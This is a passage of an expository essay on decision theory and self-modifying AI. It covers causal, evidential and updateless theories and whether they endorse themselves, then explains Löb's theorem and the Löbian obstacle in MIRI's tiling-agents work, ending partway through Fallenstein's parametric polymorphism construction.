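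A system that would take this chance to rewrite itself is safe, since the researcher can foresee the rewrite from the original code. But a CDT agent considers the researcher's prediction to be outside its control. If he predicts that it will refuse, there will be no virus and the rewrite is unnecessary. If he predicts that it will pay, the virus will come, and refusing will cost $150 million while paying would cost $100 million. The agent therefore leaves its code alone, and the researcher foresees that too. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that an agent certain he will predict payment would pay $49 million to avoid the rewrite. Any successor that a CDT agent would build reasons the same way.

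This successor endorses itself, at least where other agents respond only to what it does and not to its algorithm itself. It judges every further rewrite by what its choices could have affected at t, and by that standard it already chooses as well as possible. It still loses $100 million to the researcher, while an agent with a different algorithm loses nothing.

A causal theorist can consistently answer that the successor has made no mistake, since the original agent only wanted to cause good outcomes and had no causal influence on what the researcher had already learned. But CDT's critics recommend the rewrite because agents whose choices others can foresee do better with another algorithm, and that is just as true when the prediction is based on old code. *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory* claims that any sufficiently powerful intelligence built to use CDT would soon stop using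 it. That could be true even if the replacement is not the theory the critics want.

A CDT agent may be able to avoid some of these losses by changing its beliefs about where it is, without changing its decision rule. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) start from the possibility that the player in Newcomb's problem is a simulation that the Predictor is running to decide whether to fill the box. If so, taking one box causes the Predictor to fill it. Suppose the player cares about the real player's winnings and gives probability q to being the simulation. Taking one box then gains $1,000,000 with probability q and gives up $1,000 with probability 1 − q, so it is better once q is above about 0.1%. Cooper and colleagues look for reasonable beliefs of this kind that would lead CDT to follow the best advance policy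 in Newcomb-like problems generally.

### Counterfactual mugging

EDT has trouble with a problem that Nesov describes in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), although it may look like the better starting point because it takes one box however long ago the Predictor acted. Omega, a superintelligence that is always honest and can predict your choices, tells you that it tossed a fair coin, which came up tails, and asks you for $100. If it had come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, provided that you would have paid the $100 on tails. You will never meet Omega again, and paying will bring you nothing.

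Before the toss, the two policies have these values:

- Pay if asked: ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950.
- Refuse if asked: $0.

Someone who knew about the game in advance would want to commit to paying, for example by signing a contract to forfeit $1,000 for refusing. Nesov's player hears about the game too late to do so. After seeing tails, a CDT agent refuses because paying causes only a loss. An EDT agent also refuses, because it already knows that the coin came up tails, and so would learn from its decision to pay only that it will be $100 poorer.

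Both agents update, meaning they revise their probabilities based on what they see and then choose using the revised ones. They should have bound themselves to pay according to the probabilities they held before the toss, but according to their revised probabilities, they are better off not having done so. Whether such an agent wants a different algorithm therefore depends on when it considers the question. If it expects more offers of this kind, it will want to change before the next toss.

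Paying isn't the best policy in every world. One commenter on Nesov's post imagined "No-mega", which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Let p be the probability of meeting No-mega rather than Omega. The policy of paying is then worth (1 − p) × $4,950 and the policy of refusing is worth p × $10,000, so paying is better only if p is below about 33%. Another commenter replied that an agent should do what its past self would have committed to, and that its past self had no more reason to expect No-mega than an opposite being that rewards people who pay. This seems fair, but it makes the answer depend on the probabilities the agent started with.

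### Choosing without updating

An agent could avoid the need for a contract by always choosing as it would have wanted to in advance. Wei Dai described such an algorithm, which became known as updateless decision theory (UDT), in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). The agent treats the world as a program that calls the agent's own algorithm as a subroutine. If it is unsure which program the world is, it gives each candidate a probability. Its input is all its memories and perceptions. For each possible output, the agent considers how these programs would run if its algorithm returned that output for that input. It returns the output with the highest expected utility, without lowering any program's probability because of what it has seen.

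Dai applies this to counterfactual mugging with an agent that starts with $100. If its algorithm returns "pay" when Omega asks, the agent ends with $0 on tails and $10,100 on heads, for an average of $5,050. If its algorithm returns "refuse", it ends with $100 either way. So it pays, even though it can see that the coin came up tails.

An updateless agent can still respond to evidence. In Dai's example, an agent must state the probability that the next ball drawn from an urn will be red, and is scored on accuracy. The urn starts with five red and five white balls. The best rule is to give the proportion of red balls remaining, so the agent says 5/10 at first and 4/9 after one red ball is drawn. An updating agent would give the same answers, but the updateless agent reaches them by asking which answer to each possible history would score best on average.

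Soares and Fallenstein separate two ideas in UDT. The first is to choose a policy covering every possible observation, instead of choosing an action after each observation. A version of CDT that did this would refuse to pay a blackmailer whose prediction was based on its current code. It would still give in to the researcher who has its old code, because its choice of policy doesn't causally affect what he learned from that code. The second idea, which handles this case, is to treat every instance of an algorithm as producing the same output. With both ideas, the agent in the copying case cooperates even if it missed its chance at step 1, because it reasons that its copy will make the same choice.

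The second idea requires working out what would follow if an algorithm returned something it doesn't return. Dai left this to an unspecified "mathematical intuition subroutine", and Soares and Fallenstein wrote in 2014 that nobody had a fully satisfactory way to formalize it. UDT removes the particular reason for regret in counterfactual mugging, since seeing the coin no longer changes what the agent wants to do. Showing that a UDT agent would approve of successors like itself requires separate results about tiling.

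### Should a good theory recommend itself?

Philosophers have a similar test that doesn't depend on self-editing machines. In a 1982 paper, Brian Skyrms treated the choice of a decision rule as a decision problem, and called a rule self-recommending if it would choose itself. In *On choosing how to choose*, Pettigrew (2023) argues that a theory that fails this test cannot be correct.

One of Pettigrew's arguments starts from the usual practice of criticizing a decision theory by finding a case in which it does badly. A theory that does badly in one case might make up for it in others. Weighing the cases requires a decision theory, and the only one that doesn't beg the question is the theory under examination. His other argument supposes that a theory is correct, so that the options it permits are exactly the rational ones. If the theory also forbids people to use it, then it is irrational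 to use a theory that always gives the right answer. He thinks this can't be so, at least for an ideal agent who has no trouble working out what the theory recommends.

He applies the test to agents who know they will face a simple choice between two options but don't know which choice it will be. Standard expected utility theory recommends itself, but several rivals don't, including one that lets agents give extra weight to the worst outcomes.

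A theory that recommends itself isn't necessarily correct, as Pettigrew says. A theory that permits every option permits its own use. A less obvious example is maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The agent might face a choice in which both options are worth nothing, so the worst outcome of using *any* theory is zero. No theory has a better worst outcome than maximin, so maximin recommends itself. Yet it allows someone to choose an option worth 0 or ½ over one worth 0 or 1 in the same circumstances. Pettigrew fixes this by forbidding such choices, but the revised rule still recommends itself and ignores how likely the bad outcomes are.

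Some failures of self-endorsement don't count against a decision theory. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, imagines a woman who knows that a coin landed heads and that she will forget this before she has to bet on it. She would do better with a rule that always bets on heads, but only because she expects to lose information. Meacham suggests setting aside agents who expect their memory, values or willpower to fail.

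EDT and CDT still fail in some of the remaining cases. In one that Meacham uses against CDT, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time within two minutes. The pieces are worth ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on to her, but if she accepts infinitely many, she will be thrown out of Eden, which is worth −10 to her. Taking each piece makes her slightly better off whatever she does about the others, so a CDT agent accepts them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. A rule of accepting only the first hundred pieces would give her almost 1, and it is better than CDT by CDT's own standard.

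Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued that the fault in such cases lies with Eve's inability to bind herself, not with her decision theory. Meacham replies that an Eve who could bind herself would be facing a different problem, and that this doesn't excuse what the theory recommends in the original one. His "cohesive" rule tells Eve to do what she would have bound herself to do, judged by her initial probabilities, even if she can't bind herself. This is close to the first of the two ideas in UDT.

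He also observes that CDT does recommend itself if agents can bind themselves. But a CDT agent with that ability will still take both boxes and leave with $1,000 if the Predictor made its prediction before the agent was born. Philosophers and AI researchers have separately found that a CDT agent can endorse its own decision theory and still do badly when the prediction came first.

### When a theory tells people to abandon it

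The classic argument that a theory can be true without endorsing itself comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit calls a theory self-effacing if it requires people to believe some other theory. He argues that this doesn't make it false, because believing something else may simply have better results. In one of his examples, a robber threatens to hurt a man's children unless the man opens a safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that threats no longer work on him. The fact that it was rational to take the drug doesn't make what he does under its influence rational.

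Parfit's example challenges Pettigrew's direct argument by showing that using a correct theory can be irrational if someone punishes people for using it. Pettigrew's test excludes this possibility, because it equates the value of using a theory with the value of the options the theory selects. His argument is persuasive for problems where the two values are equal. In Newcomb's problem, however, the Predictor responds to what the player is disposed to do, and a causal theorist can treat the wish to be a one-boxer as Parfit treats the wish to take the drug.

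The same disagreement appears in the debate over functional decision theory (FDT), Yudkowsky and Soares's later theory in the same family as TDT and UDT. Schwarz, who refereed their paper for a philosophy journal, objects to FDT in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He grants that people known to refuse blackmailers will face less blackmail, and that an engineer designing an agent should take this into account. But he thinks that someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 should obviously pay, however they came to be in that position. Like Joyce, Schwarz distinguishes the best algorithm to have from the best act to perform.

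Schwarz doubts that FDT always wins even as an answer to the engineer's question. Someone might punish agents for using FDT, and an engineer who expected that would build something else. An engineer could also keep CDT and change what the agent cares about. An agent proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in will refuse under CDT. In Schwarz's later example, Newcomb's Revenge, agents disposed to two-box get the million. Defenders of FDT can exclude some of these cases as unfair, but Schwarz objects that they have no neutral definition of fairness on which FDT always does at least as well as its rivals.

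MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) contains the best-known case against acting on an algorithm that one would have endorsed beforehand. A player must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will kill her if she takes that box, and taking Right costs $100. A predictor put the bomb in Left because it predicted that she would take Right, and it makes only one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. FDT recommends Left. Before the prediction, this looks like a good policy because it saves $100 almost every time at a tiny risk of death, but the player looking at the bomb knows that following it will kill her.

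One reply in the comments on Schwarz's post is that almost nobody who follows FDT will end up in such a position, so the theory still does better on average. Schwarz accepts that it does so for selfish agents in many cases, but thinks a better test is how a theory performs in each decision problem, however the agent came to face it. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) defends the theory by stressing that the player and the predictor are computing the same function, just as someone predicting a calculator's answer does the same addition as the calculator. If so, the player's choice and the prediction should match. That explains why the policy is good in advance, but it doesn't give the player a reason to take Left once she can see the bomb there.

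Self-endorsement doesn't show that a decision theory is good, since maximin endorses itself and so does the successor that a CDT agent would build. Whether a good theory must endorse itself depends on what the theory is for. As an account of which acts are rational, CDT could be correct even if it recommends that people stop following it. A program that can edit its own code will in practice keep its algorithm only if the algorithm endorses itself, but it is reasonable to require this only for the problems the program expects to meet. No agent that cares about outcomes can endorse its own algorithm on every possible problem, because a threat like the one in the Alphabetical Box could target any algorithm.

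## Proving a successor safe, and why Löb's theorem gets in the way

A successor that reasons for itself is harder to judge than a CDT agent's one-boxing patch. MIRI's *New Research Page and Two New Articles* (2013) announced Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft paper on this problem, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. The paper's central example is an agent that acts only on proofs and considers building another agent with the same rule. The natural proof that the second agent is safe needs an assumption that the first agent can't prove.

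### Why proofs rather than tests

Testing each new version of a program leaves small risks that add up over many rewrites, though it looks more practical than proving the version safe. If the tests let through a fatal fault in only one rewrite in a thousand, the chance of getting through a thousand rewrites without one is about 37% (0.999^1000). A fault in the code that represents the goal would be especially bad, because later versions would preserve the wrong goal.

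Risk doesn't accumulate in this way with proofs. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky's post accompanying the draft, points out that if the axioms are true, the thousandth proof is as reliable as the first. If one of the axioms is false, any of the proofs may mislead, but the designer takes that risk once instead of a thousand times. Proof also suits computer chips, where Yudkowsky expects early self-modification to happen. A chip is far more predictable than the world outside it, so a program may be able to prove what a change to its own code will do.

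Yudkowsky doesn't expect a realistic AI to work like the agents in the paper. He compares them to an imaginary machine that plays perfect chess using infinite computing power. Being able to describe that machine isn't nearly enough to build Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. But someone who couldn't describe even the infinite machine would be confused about chess and would have no hope of building one with limited computing power. Yudkowsky admits he can't be certain the comparison holds for self-modifying AI.

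### An agent that acts only on proofs

The paper calls the first agent A1. It lives in a small world that it knows completely, where nothing happens by chance and nothing comes in from outside. It reasons in a formal theory, T, which contains arithmetic and a set of axioms describing this world. Any outcome either meets its goal or doesn't, with no degrees in between. A1 can also do nothing, which leads to a harmless "null" outcome. For brevity, call a result *acceptable* if it is either the goal or the null outcome. A1 then follows this rule:

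> Do an act only after finding a proof in T that, if the agent does it, the result will be acceptable.

The rule specifies which acts A1 may take, but not which of them it should prefer. If A1 finds no suitable proof, it does nothing.

The paper's example uses two registers, which are slots in a computer's memory that each hold a number. The agent receives $20 if it writes two numbers there that add up to 8 and multiply to 12. It receives $0 if it writes nothing and loses $1,000 if it writes a wrong pair. A1 can solve the problem directly by finding the roots of x² − 8x + 12 = (x − 2)(x − 6), which are 2 and 6. Checking that 2 + 6 = 8 and 2 × 6 = 12 gives A1 a short proof that writing these numbers earns $20, so it may go ahead.

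Now suppose that A1 hasn't solved the equations but can build a second agent, A0, and let it handle the registers. A0 has the same theory, goal and rule, and perhaps a faster processor. Anyone who trusts T can see that this is a good idea, because A0 will either write a pair it has proved correct or leave the registers alone, so the result will be $20 or $0 and never the penalty. But building A0 is itself an act, so A1 needs a proof in T that the result will be acceptable.

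A1 could work through A0's whole search in advance and prove that it ends with 2 and 6, but then A1 would have solved the equations itself. Delegation is useful only if A1 can approve A0 based on A0's rule alone.

### The proof that A1 needs

The obvious argument for building A0 goes like this:

1. A0's code lets it do an act only if it has found a proof in T that the act's result will be acceptable.
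2. Suppose that A0 does some act b. Then T proves the statement "if A0 does b, the result will be acceptable".
3. Whatever T proves is true.
4. So if A0 does b, the result will be acceptable.
5. A0 does b, by the supposition in line 2, so the result will be acceptable.
6. The same reasoning covers every act that A0 might take, so building A0 is acceptable.

A1 can establish line 1 by reading the program's code. Lines 2, 4, 5 and 6 need only elementary logic. The remaining line, line 3, is the soundness schema for T, which contains the statement "if T proves P, then P" for every formula P.

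A person who uses T presumably believes all of these statements, since there's little point in proving things in a theory one doesn't trust. But A1's rule requires a proof in T, so T would have to prove its own soundness schema. A1 needs only the cases used in line 4, where P has the form "if A0 does b, the result will be acceptable". Requiring T to prove just these cases is still too much, because Löb's theorem applies to each formula separately.

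### Löb's theorem

Gödel had studied a sentence that asserts its own unprovability. In a sound theory strong enough to express it, such a sentence is true and has no proof. In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked whether a sentence that asserts its own provability is true. It could seemingly be either true and provable or false and unprovable without contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* recounts how Martin Löb settled the question three years later by proving a more general result.

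Löb's theorem applies to Peano arithmetic and stronger theories, so it applies to T. If T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T proves P. Henkin's sentence is equivalent to the claim that it has a proof in T, so T proves "if this sentence is provable, then it is true". By Löb's theorem, T proves the sentence itself, so the sentence is true.

Here are three statements that one might hope to prove in Peano arithmetic:

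- "If Peano arithmetic proves 0 = 0, then 0 = 0." It does prove this one, but only because it proves 0 = 0 anyway.
- "If Peano arithmetic proves 1 = 0, then 1 = 0." It can't prove this one unless it is inconsistent, because by Löb's theorem it would then also prove 1 = 0.
- "If Peano arithmetic proves the strengthened finite Ramsey theorem, then that theorem is true." The strengthened finite Ramsey theorem is a true statement about coloring sets of numbers that Peano arithmetic is known to be unable to prove. So it can't prove this conditional either, even though the conditional's conclusion is true.

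The second statement is equivalent to the claim that Peano arithmetic is consistent, so Gödel's result that it can't prove its own consistency is a special case of Löb's theorem.

Löb's theorem also follows quickly from Gödel's result. Suppose that T proves "if T proves P, then P". Adding "P is false" to T as an axiom gives a new theory. The new theory proves that T doesn't prove P, since otherwise P would be true. It also proves that if T doesn't prove P, then adding "P is false" to T creates no contradiction. It therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's result it is inconsistent. This means that "P is false" contradicts T, so T proves P.

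A direct proof shows better where the trouble comes from. Write □P for the statement in T's own language that T proves P, and read the arrow in P → Q as "if P, then Q". The proof relies on three facts that Löb identified, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists:

- **A.** If T proves P, then T proves □P. A finished proof is a finite object, and T can verify each step in it.
- **B.** T proves □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q). Given proofs of "if P, then Q" and of P, one can join them to make a proof of Q, and T knows this.
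- **C.** T proves □P → □□P. In other words, T also knows that fact A holds.

The proof also needs a sentence S that amounts to "if T proves this sentence, then P". Arithmetic has no word for "this sentence", but Gödel found a way to give every formula a code number and to construct sentences that refer to their own codes. His method yields a sentence S for which T proves that S is equivalent to □S → P. Now assume that T proves □P → P. All of the following are things that T proves:

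1. S → (□S → P). This is one half of the equivalence that defines S.
2. □(S → (□S → P)). T has just proved line 1, so by fact A it can prove that line 1 is provable.
3. □S → □(□S → P). This follows from line 2 by fact B. If S has a proof, so does what S says.
4. □S → (□□S → □P). This uses fact B again, on the right-hand side of line 3.
5. □S → □□S. This is fact C.
6. □S → □P. Lines 4 and 5 give this, since a proof of S supplies everything that line 4 asks for.
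7. □S → P. This combines line 6 with the assumption that T proves □P → P, which hasn't come in until now.
8. S. Line 7 is exactly what S says, so the other half of the equivalence gives S.
9. □S. T has just proved S, so fact A applies.
10. P. This follows from lines 7 and 9.

Lines 1 to 6 hold for any P and show only that if S has a proof, then P has one too. The assumption then lets us go from "P has a proof" to "P", and we use that step to prove S. The argument works whatever P is about and whether or not P is true.

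T can't in general prove "if T proves P, then P", partly because T's formulas can refer to proofs only through their code numbers. In T's language, "T proves P" means that some number codes a proof of P. The axioms of arithmetic are meant to describe the ordinary whole numbers, but they also hold in structures that contain extra "numbers" larger than all the ordinary ones. One of these extra numbers might pass the formal test for coding a proof of P even though no finite proof of P exists. T's axioms don't rule out such structures, so T can't in general prove that P holds whenever some number codes a proof of it.

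### What the theorem does to A1

Let P be "if A0 writes this pair, the result will be acceptable". To rely on A0's proof of P without having seen it, A1 needs T to prove "if T proves P, then P". By Löb's theorem, T proves this only if it also proves P. A1 can therefore trust A0's judgment only about acts that A1's own theory already proves acceptable. The ten steps above would turn any proof that A0 is trustworthy about an act into a proof that the act is acceptable.

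The problem arises even for the simple arithmetic in the register example. To keep the logic simple, suppose that A0 writes a pair only if it finds a proof in T that the sum is 8 and the product is 12. A1 wants to be sure that A0 won't write 3 and 5. A1 knows that 3 × 5 is 15, and T proves that 3 × 5 isn't 12. But A1 has to rule out that T also proves that 3 × 5 is 12. If T proved both, it would be inconsistent, and an inconsistent theory proves everything. So showing that A0 will never find a proof for 3 and 5 means showing that T is consistent, which T can't do.

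If A0 searches only proofs below a certain length, A1 could in principle check them all and confirm that none leads to a wrong pair, but it would again be doing A0's work beforehand.

A0 may still be safe. If T is sound, A0 will never write a wrong pair, and an observer who believes T is sound can say so with confidence. A1's difficulty is that its rule requires a proof that isn't available in the theory the rule mentions.

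If we give A1 line 3 as a set of new axioms, it uses a stronger theory, T′, which consists of T and the soundness schema for T. A1 can then prove that an agent using T is safe, but it has no proof that an agent using T′ is safe. It can therefore approve its old design but not its new one. To avoid this, we could use Gödel's coding method to write a theory whose axioms assert the soundness of that same theory, including the new axioms. But this theory proves "if this theory proves P, then P" for every formula P, so by Löb's theorem it proves every P. An agent using it could prove that any action is safe, including writing 3 and 5.

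Because of Löb's theorem, the argument in lines 1 to 6 fails for *every* successor that follows A1's rule with A1's theory, even an exact copy of A1. This causes more trouble than the more familiar limitation that some safe programs have no proof of their safety. That limitation means any agent that insists on proofs will turn down a few good rewrites, which a designer could probably accept, since the agent could look for a different improvement.

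### Trust that runs downhill

An agent using T′ can approve an agent using T, so delegation isn't impossible. It just needs a builder with a stronger theory than its successor. One can prepare for several generations by stacking theories:

- T₀ contains arithmetic and the facts about the world.
- T₁ contains T₀ and the soundness schema for T₀.
- T₂ contains T₁ and the soundness schema for T₁, and so on.

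An agent that reasons in T₂ can build one that reasons in T₁, which can build one that reasons in T₀. The last agent can't use this argument to approve any successor that acts on proofs in T₀. A rewritten version of itself is also a successor, so the agent can't approve that either, unless it can foresee what the new version will do. An agent that starts with T₁₀₀ can go through a hundred generations before its line of successors reaches T₀.

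Starting with infinitely many levels doesn't remove the limit. Let T∞ be the theory that contains T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on. An agent using T∞ can prove that each of these theories is sound, because the schema for each is among the axioms of the next. But Löb's theorem applies to T∞ as well, so the agent can't approve a successor that also uses T∞. It has to choose a particular level for its successor, such as T₁₀₀₀₀₀₀, and whichever level it chooses, the number of generations from there is finite.

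Each step down the stack also leaves the agent with a weaker theory. For example, a builder using T₁ can prove that T₀ is consistent, but the agent at the bottom, using T₀, can't. This doesn't affect the register problem, which needs only a little arithmetic. It matters more for a program that is supposed to improve itself, because each version is less able to justify further changes. An agent also can't move up the stack. T₁ includes everything in T₀, so a proof in T₀ that T₁ is sound would also prove that T₀ is sound.

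This predicament is called the Löbian obstacle. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* defines it as the inability to form trust when all the agents share the same axioms and trust means being able to prove that later agents' conclusions will be true. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff say the obstacle arises when one builds the formalism in the most straightforward way, and they describe technical ways to avoid it.

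### Three requirements that produce the obstacle

Löb's theorem becomes an obstacle only because Yudkowsky and Herreshoff want three things from A1 at once.

One of these requirements is the Vingean principle, named after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. It requires the kind of trust involved in Vingean reflection. Deep Blue's programmers, for example, had good reason to think it would play well, although they couldn't have said which move it would make. By 2015 this had become a research problem in its own right. MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduced a paper on how an agent can reason reliably about far more intelligent future versions of itself. Without the Vingean principle, A1 could avoid Löb's theorem by predicting A0's entry in the registers and checking that it is correct.

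Tiling is also a requirement, so A0 should have the same design as A1. An agent that gives up tiling can use the stack of theories, but each generation will have a weaker design than the one before.

The paper's remaining requirement, the naturalistic principle, is that an agent should treat itself and its successors as parts of the environment. A1 has to judge "build A0" the same way as "write 2 and 6", by proving what will happen in the world if it takes that action. This is an early form of the concern behind Demski and Garrabrant's later work on embedded agents.

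The naturalistic principle also extends the obstacle to agents that never build anything. Suppose the registers are about to close, and A1 can press a button that keeps them open until tomorrow, which would give it another day to work on the equations. A1 will still act on proofs in T tomorrow, and today it has to prove that its future self won't write a wrong pair. That proof has the same gap at line 3, so A1 can't justify giving itself more time to think.

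A commenter on *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* asked why a pocket calculator doesn't run into the same problem, since it also changes its internal state as it works. One difference is that a calculator computes its later answers without having to decide whether they will be right. The obstacle affects only agents that have to reach conclusions about their own future conclusions. Another commenter argued that this ability is desirable, because a sophisticated agent should look for information when it expects the information to improve its later decisions, not because somebody built in the rule that information is good.

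### Avoiding the obstacle by treating successors as a special case

If A1 doesn't have to treat its successors like the rest of the world, its designer can give it a separate rule for them:

> The agent may also build any agent whose code provably makes it follow these same two rules, using the same theory T.

A1 can now approve A0 after reading its code. The approval needs only line 1 of the earlier argument, adapted to mention both rules, so it doesn't require the soundness schema. A0 can approve a successor in the same way, and the design tiles with no loss of strength between generations. If T is sound, no agent in the series will write a wrong pair in the registers.

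This changes why A1 approves A0, although it looks like a complete solution and several readers of the paper have suggested something like it. A1 now relies on a proof that A0 fits a description, and on its designer's word that things fitting this description are all right to build, rather than on what A0 will do. The designer can defend the rule by appealing to the soundness of T, but A1 can't follow that defense. If offered a slightly different rule for successors, A1 couldn't work out whether the new rule was better or worse for its goal.

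A second problem with the special rule is that it ignores everything about A0 other than its deliberate acts. Suppose A0's processor produces enough heat to corrupt the registers, so that running A0 would change a blank register into a wrong number. A1's original rule would require it to consider this, because A1 would have to prove that the result of building A0 is acceptable. The special rule wouldn't, because it covers only how A0 decides what to do. A designer could add conditions about heat, power and memory, but she would then be doing the reasoning that A1 was supposed to do.

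The special rule also requires A1 to decide what counts as a successor, that is, an agent with the approved code. A1 might buy a theorem prover and connect it to the registers, or hire a person who promises to write only numbers she has checked. The naturalistic principle treats these cases like building A0, because all of them are arrangements of physical things that affect the registers.

Drawing the boundary around the agent itself can be just as awkward. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, thinks from outside the world it thinks about. Yudkowsky mentions the "anvil problem" among its known faults. AIXI can't represent its own hardware as part of the world, so it can't understand that dropping an anvil on that hardware would end its thinking.

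Finally, the special rule fixes T permanently, so no successor may use a different theory, however good the reasons for changing. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post suggested accepting a similar restriction, under which an agent could change its beliefs but not its thinking and decision algorithms. Such an agent couldn't ruin itself by, for example, overwriting its beliefs with the digits of pi. The commenter acknowledged that the restriction might also keep it from ever becoming very intelligent.

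Whether these costs are too high depends on what the agent is for. If a program only has to solve equations and will run on hardware its designers understand well, a fixed rule for successors may be adequate. The naturalistic principle matters more for a program meant to redesign itself in ways its designers haven't foreseen, because they can't write the rule for those cases in advance.

### What the paper takes for granted

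Yudkowsky and Herreshoff assume A1's decision rule and ask whether an agent with that rule can approve another agent, so their model is little help in judging whether the rule is a good way to make decisions. The rule connects an act to its result by logical implication (if the agent does b, then the result is acceptable). They acknowledge in a footnote that one might have expected causal consequence instead.

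The two can differ. In formal logic, "if the agent does b, then the result is acceptable" counts as true whenever the agent doesn't do b, whatever b would have caused. Suppose T proved that A1 won't write 3 and 5. T would then also prove that if A1 writes 3 and 5, the result is acceptable, because the "if" part is false. Agents that decide by proving things about their own actions have to deal with this, and designing such agents is a separate branch of decision theory. The Löbian obstacle remains either way, because A0 needs line 3 however one reads the "if" in its proofs.

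So the paper doesn't address the question on which CDT and EDT disagree, or whether A1 would prefer another decision algorithm to its own. Even if A1 is content with its rule and wants only to build a copy of itself, it may be unable to prove that the copy is safe.

In another footnote, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff say they are not predicting that the obstacle will prevent anyone from building advanced AI. In the discussion of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, one reply says, "Nobody said you needed to solve the Lob problem to build an AGI." (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) Another reply says that anyone who builds a safe self-modifying AI will by definition have got past the problem, perhaps as a side effect of solving something else. Working on the problem directly is a way to get started, because an attempted proof either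 works or doesn't, and a failed attempt shows exactly which step is missing.

The most obvious difference between A1 and a realistic agent is that A1 never faces uncertainty. The abstract in MIRI's announcement says the paper extends its methods to partly unknown environments and, in a very crude form, to probabilities, but leaves open what rule a self-modifying agent should use when it can't be certain. According to Demski and colleagues, Stuart Armstrong noted in the same year that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason probabilistically, but he didn't show that such agents tile.

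## How far the obstacle has been overcome

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked four things of a solution to the Löbian obstacle:

- **Indefinitely tiling trust.** An agent can approve a successor of its own design, which can approve another, and so on forever.
- **Coherent quantified belief.** If an agent can prove that every case of a general statement has a proof, it can also prove the general statement.
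- **Reflective trust.** If an agent can prove that its own theory proves a statement, it can act on the statement without first writing out the proof.
- **Naturalistic trust.** An agent can rely on another reasoner in its environment, such as a theorem prover it has bought, when it knows that this reasoner uses the same theory.

They say they reached only the first two. Their paper gives two constructions that let an agent approve a successor's actions, but each has a drawback.

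### An endless sequence of theories

The stack T₀, T₁, T₂ runs out because it has a lowest theory. An endless sequence of theories would avoid this, but the simple version of that idea fails. In that version, each theory in the sequence U₀, U₁, U₂ and so on contains arithmetic and the soundness schema for the next, so an agent using U₀ could build one using U₁, which could build one using U₂, and so on indefinitely. But if arithmetic can prove that every theory in the sequence contains the soundness schema for the next, an extension of Gödel's argument shows that all of them are inconsistent.

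The first construction avoids this by attaching a condition to each link. The condition concerns Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), the usual axioms for sets, which are much stronger than arithmetic. In outline, Uₙ contains arithmetic and the following assertion for every formula:

> If no number up to n codes a proof of a contradiction in ZF, then whatever Uₙ₊₁ proves is true.

If ZF is consistent, then for any particular n, arithmetic can prove that no number up to n encodes a proof of a contradiction in ZF, by checking the numbers one by one. Uₙ therefore proves that Uₙ₊₁ is sound, so an agent using Uₙ can approve one using Uₙ₊₁. But no theory in the sequence proves that this continues forever, because that would require proving that ZF is consistent.

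The drawback is that every theory in the sequence proves that ZF is *inconsistent*. Each theory can prove that an endless chain of trust is impossible, so it proves that the chain stops somewhere, and only a contradiction in ZF could stop it. This theorem is false if ZF is consistent, as almost all mathematicians believe. Proving it doesn't make the theories contradict themselves, because they never prove that any particular number codes the contradiction. The code could be one of the extra "numbers" that the axioms of arithmetic fail to rule out.

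How much harm the false theorem does depends on the agent's goal. A consistent theory that contains arithmetic can't wrongly prove that a program will *never* write 3 and 5 in the registers. If the program did write them, the theory could prove this by tracing the finite number of steps up to that point, and so would be inconsistent. But a consistent theory can wrongly prove that a program will *eventually* do something, just as Uₙ proves that a search for a contradiction in ZF will eventually succeed.

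### Putting a task off forever

In *Problems of Self-Reference in Self-Improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, from 2014, Fallenstein and Soares describe how an agent with too much trust in itself can go wrong. They call it the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent has to make sure that a button gets pressed, on any day at all. Each day it leaves the button to the next day's version of itself if it can prove that the button will still get pressed. It reasons as follows:

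1. Tomorrow's version will either press the button or leave it.
2. Tomorrow's version will leave it only after proving that the button will get pressed later.
3. Whatever tomorrow's version proves is true.
4. So the button will get pressed in either case, and today's version can leave it.

Every day's version reasons this way, so nobody ever presses the button.

Agents using U₀, U₁, U₂ and so on can use line 3, and they fall into the trap. Each one proves that the button will get pressed on some day. The false theorem about ZF keeps this from being a contradiction. If a contradiction in ZF turned up one day, the chain of trust would break and that day's agent would have to press the button itself, but this never happens if ZF is consistent.

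These agents have indefinitely tiling trust and still fail at their goal, so such trust isn't enough. Fallenstein and Soares present the paradox and the Löbian obstacle as a dilemma for simple designs. Either the agent can put off an important task forever, or it can't justify even obviously safe rewrites of itself.

### Safety for κ steps

The second construction is Fallenstein's *parametric polymorphism*, a term from programming, where it describes code that works unchanged for many types of data. Here a single proof has to work for any whole number. Fallenstein adds a symbol, κ, to the language of arithmetic to stand for an unspecified whole number. The agent's theory, K, contains arithmetic and this assertion for every formula φ:

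> If κ is greater than 0 and K proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1) is true.

This is weaker than the soundness schema, because K vouches for its own theorems only after lowering κ by one.

The agent may do an act only after proving in K that nothing bad will happen for the next κ steps. To approve a successor with the same theory and rule, it argues as follows:

1. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove, so suppose κ is greater than 0.
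2. Building the successor takes one step, and the agent checks directly that nothing bad happens in that step.
3. The successor will then act only on a proof in K that nothing bad will happen for the next κ steps.
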